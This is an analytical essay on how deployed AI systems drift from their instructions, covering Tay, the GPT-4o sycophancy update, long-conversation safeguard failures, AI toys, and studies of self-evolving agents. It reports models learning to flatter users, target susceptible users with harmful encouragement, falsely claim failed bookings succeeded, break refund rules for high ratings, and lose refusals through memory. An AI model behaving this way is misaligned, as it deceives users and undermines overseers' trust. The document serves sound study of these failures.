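A security hole may also hurt people who give no feedback. The programmer who accepted the code might never suffer from it, while the customers whose data leaks cannot reject Composer's edit. Cursor's argument works best for failures that quickly and visibly inconvenience the programmer.

On the Etzionis' ward, the two roles are separate from the start, because the assistant learns from nurses but patients suffer if it stops sending alerts. If it learned Composer's second habit, it would ask a patient to describe the pain again instead of alerting a nurse. The patient might be frustrated, but the nurse would notice only a quieter shift. If the hospital asked nurses to rate the assistant, their ratings might go up.

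The hospital could ask patients whether help arrived and include their answers in the reward. This would restore some of the pressure from users that Cursor relies on, but sedated, confused or very ill patients might not be able to answer. If the software discarded every complaint for which the patient gave no answer, it would repeat Cursor's mistake of discarding broken tool calls. Failures affecting the sickest patients would carry no penalty, and the assistant could learn to neglect them most.

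Monitoring carries over to the ward better than user feedback does. Cursor could see Composer's edits declining because it compared them with users' requests, and the hospital could compare alerts with complaints. But it would need a count of complaints that doesn't depend on what the assistant has learned. Suppose 100 patients complain and the assistant sends 90 alerts. If it later recognises only 20 of the same 100 complaints and sends 18 alerts, its own records will still show alerts for 90 per cent of complaints.

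## Chatbots changed by the people who talk to them

In the Etzionis' childcare example, unlike their hospital ward example, someone is trying to change the AI. A person coaxes an internet-connected robot nanny into sharing private information about the children it looks after, despite the safeguards in its original program. The Etzionis give no further detail, but they remind readers about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was agreeing with Hitler less than a day after its release.

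Suppose a stranger talks to the nanny for an hour, until it tells him which school a child attends. If the nanny learns online, the conversation may have changed its weights and made it more likely to tell the next caller too. If many homes share the model, children in other homes are also at risk. If the weights are fixed, the conversation changed only the text the model was working from, and the next caller starts a new conversation with the same safeguards the stranger faced at first.

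The makers have to repair or replace a model whose weights have changed. If the weights are fixed, ending the conversation is enough, but the safeguards may fail again with anyone equally patient. A system with an external memory falls between these two cases.

The Etzionis present the nanny as a learning system that strays from its guidelines, but later in the paper they list users' attempts to get around instructions and the system's own learning as separate causes of straying. The nanny could be an example of either.

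### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, as an experiment in casual conversation with young Americans. The company took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted tweets that supported genocide and denied the Holocaust. On 25 March, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked a vulnerability that some users exploited in a coordinated attack. Tay was briefly online again on 30 March, which Microsoft said was an accident.

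Many people took this as a case of a machine learning bad behavior from its users. Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, compared Tay to a parrot in a seedy bar, which picks up bad words without knowing what they mean. The Etzionis add that Tay may not have malfunctioned. They think it worked as its programmers had instructed, and they blame the language filters, which the programmers had designed badly.

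But some of the worst messages required no learning. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to, and journalists found that users had produced many of the offensive posts this way. We can infer from these posts that the filter failed, but not whether the model changed. Tay composed other posts itself, such as when someone asked whether a certain comedian was an atheist and it brought Hitler into its answer unprompted. It might have picked this up from users that day or from the public data that Microsoft had used to build it.

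Microsoft could have shown whether Tay had learned from its users by asking the final version and a copy saved at launch the same questions. It published no such comparison, and Lee did not identify the vulnerability in his apology. Tay is therefore weaker evidence of learning from users than people often assume.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, ChatGPT's users helped to change it without meaning to. At the time, the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI periodically replaced with a retrained version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during this training, several reward signals rate the model's replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them.

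The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after a reply. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, along with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them too much).

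OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and then combines them, and each of these had looked beneficial. Invented numbers can illustrate how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. A user describes a bad business plan, and an honest reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.3 lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the reward, the honest reply still leads by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If a second change takes 0.1 off the lead, the honest reply would stay ahead by 0.1 with that change alone, but with both changes the flattering reply would lead by 0.025.

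| Changes included in the update | Lead of the honest reply |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.200 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.075 |
| Second change only | 0.100 |
| Both | −0.025 |

Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead. With both, training favours flattery.

OpenAI also tested the combined model, but the tests did not reveal the problem. The model did well on stored sets of questions, and the people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. However, OpenAI judges such trials partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to the reward, and a model trained to get approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. The alarm filter on the short-staffed ward looked better than it was for a similar reason.

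None of the checks before release tracked sycophancy, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was possible only because OpenAI still had the old weights.

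Neither the users nor OpenAI intended this. Each user had rated a reply, probably without thinking about what ChatGPT would tell anyone else. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The update was therefore a real case of drift from instructions, in a product that 500 million people were using every week.

The thumbs signal's share of the change is less certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published results from retraining the model with one change left out at a time. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help less than it seems. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophancy increased people's trust in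 AI models, so users may stay satisfied with a flattering chatbot for a long time.

### How strongly people reward agreement

The same paper found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more often than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Evidence is mixed on whether people like flattery. If they do, training models on their opinions could teach the models to flatter.

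Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large datasets in which people had compared replies and picked the better one. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28 per cent of comparisons, less agreeable in 20 per cent, and equally agreeable in the rest. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, in which case a good reply should agree.

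When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23 points, while the international annotators slightly preferred replies that agreed less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this difference depends partly on what people were asked to do. Someone voting in Chatbot Arena may choose the reply she likes, whereas an annotator on a project about values may think harder about which reply is right.

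A thumbs-up button seems closer to Chatbot Arena, although the study did not include ChatGPT's own ratings. Even a weak preference can matter, because training repeatedly reinforces whatever scores slightly higher. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of users who are right may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

Researchers also found an effect that needs no training. When they placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI reports that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse in ChatGPT, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

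### Targeting the users who can be won over

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated how much training on users' approval could change a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. The new version then talked to more simulated users.

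In each conversation, the user described a personal problem, such as a temptation to abuse drugs, asked for advice on something harmful they were thinking of trying for the first time, wanted to book a ticket, or asked about politics. In the first experiments, all the users gave feedback that the model could exploit. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug abuse and violence, leaving out the dangers when it gave advice, and agreeing with extreme political views. Models from another family, Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

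The booking conversations are the most similar to the nurse alerts. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this themselves and tended to respond badly when the model told them. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, change the subject, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea. It should have reported the error, but doing so lowered its reward, just as sending an alert that no nurse answers lowers the alert system's reward.

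Not all real users are so easy to exploit, so the researchers also ran the personal-problem conversations with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

Such a small group is enough because a model can gain its approval without losing anyone else's. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of good advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone good advice gets 98 approvals and giving everyone encouragement gets 2, but a model that can tell the groups apart can get all 100. Someone who reads a random sample of its conversations will mostly see good advice.

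The model could distinguish susceptible users from the others because each conversation began with some background on the user. The background for susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the model also targeted these users when the background did not reveal those traits, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

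Attempts to prevent the damage had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give its makers false confidence. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice. The harmful models often showed no change on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and they showed none when 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

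The users in these experiments were simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice conversations were unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on users' feedback. This is suggestive, but they do not claim to have shown that the training was the cause.

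### When the model cannot tell users apart

A chatbot often has no background on the person it is talking to. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to comfort simulated users and rewarded it according to how each user felt at the end. They varied the share of users seeking this validation from none to half between runs.

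They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Before training, it told 34 per cent of the posters at fault that they were not in the wrong, without mentioning any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged. The figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the mix.

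The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who were not about as well as before, but it sided with both more often. Asking for honesty hardly reduced this effect. The model's rate of siding with posters at fault rose 11 points when they asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong and 13 points when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

When Zhang and colleagues let the model see what each user wanted during training, it behaved more like the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It sided with at least 96 per cent of the users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. The contrast is similar to that between a hospital assistant that keeps a single estimate for the whole ward and one that keeps a separate estimate for each patient.

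Part of the explanation is that the model rarely tried challenging users during training, as Zhang and colleagues found, so it had few chances to learn that users who wanted to reflect on their behaviour might have welcomed a challenge. In the training conversations, the share of these users it sided with rose from 71 to 92 per cent.

The researchers tried a more neutral judge, replacing the user's feelings with a rating of the whole conversation by another language model, which saw neither the user's wishes nor the emotion score. Most of the effect remained, probably because the judge could still read how the user had reacted.

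This result came from one small model with simulated users, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a commercial chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also examined six publicly released models that other developers had trained to be empathetic. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six sided with them more often than the models they were built from did. The mix of users may not explain this, because the released models also differ from their originals in other ways.

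### Safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot can become less safe within a single conversation, even though none of this training takes place while someone is chatting. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a person to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

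The statement came as a lawsuit drew attention to the problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple, accuse ChatGPT of assisting in the suicide of their 16-year-old son. People in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours without wanting to get around its safeguards, so some of the longest conversations may be those where the safeguards matter most.

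The model's weights do not change during a conversation, and OpenAI does not explain why the safeguards weaken. One plausible reason is that safety training consists largely of short exchanges, so a conversation resembles the training data less as it grows to several hundred messages. The earlier messages together may also influence the model's reply more than the latest warning sign does.

Starting a new conversation should restore the safeguards, but the chatbot then lacks the warning signs from the old one. If someone talked about harming himself yesterday, a question he asks today may seem harmless to a chatbot with no record of that conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy introduced in May 2026. A separate model writes short factual notes about serious risks, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited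 time in later conversations. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a single conversation.

In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases, safe responses increased by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent where the user might harm others. The company does not give the starting rates, so an increase of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent of cases or from 60 to 90. The Decoder reports that OpenAI earlier claimed an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 per cent reliable in long, challenging conversations. A rate of 95 per cent cannot rise by half, so the two figures must come from different tests or models, and they can't be combined to estimate how often the safeguards fail now.

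### AI toys

The closest product on sale to the Etzionis' nanny is a soft toy with a chatbot inside. The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, has tested such toys for two years running. In 2025 it tested four marketed for children between 3 and 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. PIRG wrote that the toys' guardrails varied in effectiveness and "at times, can break down entirely" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). One toy discussed adult sexual topics at length.

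That toy was Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, according to aggregoctt's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a while. When PIRG tested it again a month later, its behaviour had improved.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and two, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, became less safe as the conversation went on. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that both began by treating the user as a child but later lost that context. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. Both eventually talked explicitly about sex and suggested where to find dangerous objects in the home. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the products PIRG had flagged.

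R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, blames toy makers for putting too few guardrails on chatbots designed for adults. Better design seems to help. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* notes that the safeguards against mature content in another toy, a yeti, generally worked, and that Kumma and the robot Miko 3 had improved since the year before.

The testers were adults who questioned the toys at length to find their limits, so the tests show what the toys can do, but not how often a child would encounter such behavior. PIRG worried about the recordings that toy companies collect, but unlike the Etzionis' example, the published accounts do not mention testers trying to coax a toy into revealing a child's secrets to a stranger.

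Unlike the other toys, the panda had a long-term memory that let it resume a conversation even a month later. Once its safeguards had weakened, turning it off and on again did not restore them. Cross warned that the toy could carry over what it had discussed with an adult or an older sibling when a younger child next played with it, without any coaxing from the younger child.

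## Software agents that learn from their own past results

Software agents often keep a record of what they did on earlier tasks and how well it went, and consult it when a similar task comes up. This helps them repeat what worked. But if an agent counts a task as a success whenever a customer gives a good rating, it can start repeating behaviour that earned good ratings but broke a rule still in force.

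### Learning without new weights

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent uses its external memory. After each task, software condenses the agent's actions and the feedback into a short entry. For each new task, the software puts the most relevant entries in the context window, so the agent's behaviour can change even though the model's weights stay fixed.

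Suppose the hospital assistant is an agent of this kind. A patient complains of pain at two in the morning, and the software retrieves three entries from earlier nights. Each describes a complaint, an alert that no nurse answered, and a poor result. The instruction to alert a nurse is still in the assistant's standing prompt, unchanged. But the model's input now also includes three examples of failed alerts, so it may try to reassure the patient instead.

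Some software also prunes the agent's memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that if the software keeps only the entries that improve task performance, entries about safety will gradually disappear. For example, a note to ask before deleting a backup doesn't improve the agent's score on a hundred tasks that involve no backups, so the software may remove it. The agent then has no record of the rule. Developers can avoid this by putting the rule in the standing prompt, but the hospital example shows that it may still lose influence there.

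### Refunds for good ratings

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines four things an agent can change as it learns: its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). The paper calls a harmful, unintended change of this kind "misevolution." One of its memory experiments closely resembles the Etzionis' example.

A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, served simulated customers for 100 rounds. After each round, another language model, playing the customer, gave a score and a comment, which went into the agent's memory. The researchers tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high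 rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

A single refund could matter so much because the agent sees the past success rate of each action. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in the first 50 rounds the agent explained the shop's policy to 30 customers and satisfied 12 of them (40 per cent), and offered an exchange to the other 20 and satisfied 12 (60 per cent). If the first refund then pleases the customer, refunds have a success rate of 100 per cent. An agent that chooses the action with the highest rate will offer a refund next time too.

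Offering more refunds will not correct the mistake, since most customers are happy to get their money back. The ratings measure customer satisfaction correctly but leave out what the refunds cost the shop. The agent can therefore keep breaking the refund policy and getting excellent ratings, although nobody has changed it.

Ten test requests is a small sample, and the logs show only that the refund came before the change. Deleting the refund entry from the agent's memory and repeating the test would show whether it caused the change.

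A larger experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, the researchers wrote by hand a memory of three successes and three failures, and gave it to seven leading models. None of the models behaved unsafely without a memory, but with one they did so in 71.8 per cent of cases on average. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a person who had been shot with reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. When the researchers told the models to treat the memories only as a reference and decide for themselves, the average fell to 51.4 per cent.

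Because the researchers wrote these memories, the experiment shows how models respond to a misleading record but not how often a working agent would build one. The instructions also encouraged the behaviour. In the customer-service cases, they defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so an agent that gave away refunds was partly following them. In a sales test, the simulated customer was told to give a high score only if the agent lied about a drone's features, which few real customers would do. However, many companies judge service by customers' ratings, and a refund that breaks the rules can earn a high rating.

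### Memories of harmless work

An agent can become less cautious even if its memory contains nothing about breaking rules. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through 50 ordinary programming problems three times and store the strategies it learned. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious software. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of them without the memory and 54.4 per cent with it, while the share of requests that got working malicious code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter of its answers with the memory were neither refusals nor working malicious code, as the judge's scale also had grades for irrelevant and half-finished code.

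Besides adding the memory, this comparison made the prompt much longer and added an instruction to use the stored strategies to help complete the task. Either change could have made refusals less likely. The reminder to treat memories as a reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent, so the prompt's wording clearly had some effect.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether length was the cause. They let agents build up memories from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then gave them harmful tasks. In a control condition, they removed the memory and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that two of the models carried out.

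| Model and setting | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, websites | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, websites | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |

Longer instructions made little difference, so most of the increase came from the contents of the memory. A related experiment kept the memory fixed during testing and ran seven models on three safety tests each. All 21 results were worse with the memory. Some of the differences were small enough to be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 21 went in the same direction.

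According to the researchers, this happens because the entries describe how to complete tasks but never when to stop. For example, an entry about lighting a stove is harmless until someone asks the agent to start a fire. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more entries at a time, even though each entry was harmless on its own.

Part of the increase came from agents becoming more competent. Zhao and colleagues examined cases that had gone from safe to unsafe and found some in which the agent had previously failed at the harmful task for technical reasons, and the memory had mainly helped it format its commands correctly. These cases made up 39 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's safe-to-unsafe cases in the household setting and between 18 and 33 per cent of the other models'. They aren't evidence of drift from instructions, because the agent had not necessarily become less cautious.

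When the memory also contained refusals of harmful tasks, GPT-4o carried out far fewer of those tasks, but it also completed fewer harmless ones because it had begun to refuse them too. Researchers are now working on more selective methods. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey from October 2026, lists several recent tests and defences designed for agents' memories.

### Weights, workflow and tools

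Shao and colleagues tested models whose weights had changed through self-training. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. The resulting models were all less safe than the originals, although the researchers found nothing explicitly harmful in the training data. Tests every ten training steps showed a gradual decline in safety, unlike the sudden change in the refund experiment. The researchers also tested an agent that operates a computer and had trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks. After this training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites.

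The damage was hard to undo. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. When the damage comes from entries in an agent's memory, developers can at least delete those entries.

In the workflow experiment, software searched over 20 rounds for a sequence of steps that would solve more programming problems. It began with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote an answer. The best workflow had the model write three answers independently and then choose among them. With that workflow, the model refused 5.6 per cent of requests for malicious software, down from 36.3 per cent, even though the change looks harmless.

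The selection step tended to choose more detailed answers. If it always chose code over a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three answers were refusals. If each answer independently had a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, this would happen 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6 per cent. The close match may be luck, because answers from the same model tend to be alike. But a selection step can remove most refusals without making the model itself any more willing to write harmful code. Adding a safety reminder to this step raised the refusal rate to 13.1 per cent.

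The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift. Eight models each did 25 pairs of tasks, in which they could write a tool for a harmless first task and reuse it in a second where security mattered. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. In many of these cases, the tool had a security flaw from the start, so the agent had not drifted from correct behaviour. Reuse can still cause new harm. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical data, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

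### When breaking a rule pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how an agent responds when breaking a stated rule earns more every time, which none of the experiments above did. It tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one scenario, the agent is a baker who may buy flour only from Store A, but Store B is cheaper. The test used 16 such settings and 64 prompts, and each agent made six decisions in a row. Before each decision, the agent saw all its earlier choices and the rewards they had earned. The models' weights did not change during the test.

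The researchers also trained versions of both models to follow the rules, using two methods. DPO (direct preference optimisation) teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model produce several answers and reinforces those that earn a higher reward than the rest. The table shows how often each version broke the rule, in per cent.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 |
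|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 46.9 | 53.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with DPO | 29.7 | 28.1 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 23.4 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with DPO | 18.8 | 35.9 | 40.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO | 7.8 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 20.3 |

Every version broke the rule more often by the end. The table only partly supports Han and colleagues' conclusion that the benefits of training erode quickly and that trained models converge towards untrained ones. The violation rate of Llama with GRPO began 42 percentage points below that of the untrained Llama and ended 53 points below it. The gap also widened slightly for Qwen with DPO, but it narrowed for the other two versions. After six rounds, training was still preventing many violations.

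The set-up favoured rule-breaking. Breaking a rule always earned a higher reward, the agent was never caught, and the researchers deliberately chose rules without moral weight. A model might be less likely to abandon a rule that protects patients. Occasional checks could also change what the agent learns. Suppose that following the rule earns 10 points and breaking it earns 12, but an inspector catches one violation in five and cancels the reward. Breaking the rule then earns 9.6 points on average. Even so, there is a 51 per cent chance that the agent's first three violations all go undetected, and by then its history would make rule-breaking look like the better choice.

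In another test, Qwen3-8B could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone or by using a tool, which cost more. After a series of easy problems, tool use by the version trained with GRPO fell from 8 per cent to zero, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 83 to 54 per cent. Han and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy partly to the drop in tool use. But if tool use and accuracy were measured on the same problems, that drop can explain at most 8 of the 29 percentage points lost.

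### How a choice spreads through a group

Han and colleagues also had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a game together for three rounds. Each agent chose whether to "collude," and after every round it saw what the others had done. If enough agents colluded, every agent's capital grew by 20 per cent. If too few did, those that colluded lost 20 per cent and the others kept what they had.

When collusion needed at least four agents to succeed, 76.8 per cent of the untrained agents colluded in the first round. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1 per cent with DPO and 35.7 per cent with GRPO. When a GRPO-trained group still reached four colluders, almost every agent colluded in the next round. In one such group, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts usually failed and collusion often fell almost to zero by the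 third round. The same kind of feedback can therefore also strengthen the behaviour that training had taught.

The word "collude" makes this sound worse than it was. In a version of the game reproduced in the paper's appendix, colluding means investing in a shared public pool. The instructions do not forbid this, and they tell agents to maximise their capital. In training, the agents had learned to avoid an option that their instructions gave them good reason to choose.

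Reward alone does not easily explain why the last agents joined, either. Every agent gets the reward when a round succeeds, so the three that held back in the first round had already earned the same 20 per cent as the five that took part. Joining would earn them more only if exactly three of the others colluded again. They may have been protecting the group's success or copying the majority. If several AI assistants on a hospital ward could each see that the others had stopped alerting nurses, copying could lead them to stop too.

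### Instructions that fade without a reward

An agent can also drift from its instructions during a long task even when no score rewards the drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, the agent's lasting goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it had instructions to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to return to the emissions goal by buying cleaner stocks and selling polluting ones.

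The researchers scored drift between 0 and 1 by comparing each agent with one that had pursued the emissions goal from the start. If the comparison agent put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks and the tested agent only 60 per cent, the score was 0.2. A separate score measured how much polluting stock the agent had failed to sell.

The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its goal almost perfectly after 64. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones, despite explicit instructions to sell. An investigator looking only for forbidden purchases would miss much of this drift, just as nobody on the Etzionis' ward would see an alert the assistant had not sent.

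Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the text of the profit phase. Agents drifted much less when that text was replaced with one token repeated many times, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. The researchers then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. The more of these replies the context contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. This suggests that models continue whatever pattern is in their own earlier behaviour. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

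If they are right, the rule-breaking bakers may have been copying their own earlier violations as well as responding to reward. By the sixth round, an agent's history contained both those violations and the money it had made from them. Repeating the test with equal prices at both stores would help to separate the two explanations.

The fund's agents did not learn anything that would last beyond the task. Similarly, 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, such as those in OpenAI's July post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, are not evidence of learning after deployment unless such learning is reported in the source. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a later study whose acknowledgments mention Arike's public code, is also about pressure from an agent's context.

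### Whether stronger models hold out better

The other experiments give only partial support to the idea that today's leading models resist better than the small ones Han tested. In the tests with handwritten memories, GPT-5 behaved unsafely least often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a leading model at the time, did so most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out fewer harmful web tasks than the other models in Zhao's experiments, but a fixed memory of harmless work raised the share it carried out by about the same proportion as it did for GPT-4o. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

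In a separate experiment with the investment fund, Arike and colleagues told agents to maximise profit and then showed them news articles and emails arguing for lower emissions. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most, with scores above 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the smaller ones. The messages caused the most drift when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest. When the researchers added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely, drift fell sharply in all four models. The instructions already included the same firm wording when agents had to switch from profit back to emissions, but three of the four models still drifted.

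## Rules placed outside the learning system

Unlike a learned instruction, a few lines of separate code that send an alert whenever a patient complains of pain do not weaken as the system learns. The rule can still fail if the system doesn't detect the complaint or if nurses get more alerts than they can handle.

### Rules built into the machine

The Etzionis used the hospital assistant to answer a proposal that engineers build ethical rules into the programs that control such machines. They attribute this proposal to Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, to Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, and to Alan Winfield and his colleagues. The Andersons' eldercare robot has to decide when to notify an overseer, a choice much like the hospital assistant's.

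The Etzionis object that AI caregivers change with experience and may therefore stray from built-in rules. This objection applies only to rules that learning can alter, not to fixed code that runs after the learning system has made its choice. Both kinds of rule can run on the same bedside computer, so a built-in rule may or may not last.

Learning can alter most rules for language models. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, for example, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training, so the models largely learn to follow it, including its few absolute prohibitions.

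### A penalty for breaking the rule

Makers can also lower the reward whenever the system breaks a rule. Researchers at Imperial College London tried this with the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the program learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. For each four-hour period, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment.

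The program's original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a safety researcher noticed that the program had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous decisions. Festor, Jia and colleagues then defined four such decisions in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), including leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated and giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who already had too much. They subtracted 30 points for each dangerous decision in the training records and retrained the program. They had found the 30-point figure by trial and error.

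The records contained 984,269 decision points. Doctors made a dangerous decision at 21,489 of them, the original program at 20,079, and the retrained program at 18,929. The penalty therefore reduced the program's dangerous decisions by about 6 per cent.

The penalty may have been too small to outweigh the survival gains that the program estimated for some of these decisions. The 750 states may also have been too coarse, since a dose that suits most patients in a state can be dangerous for a few.

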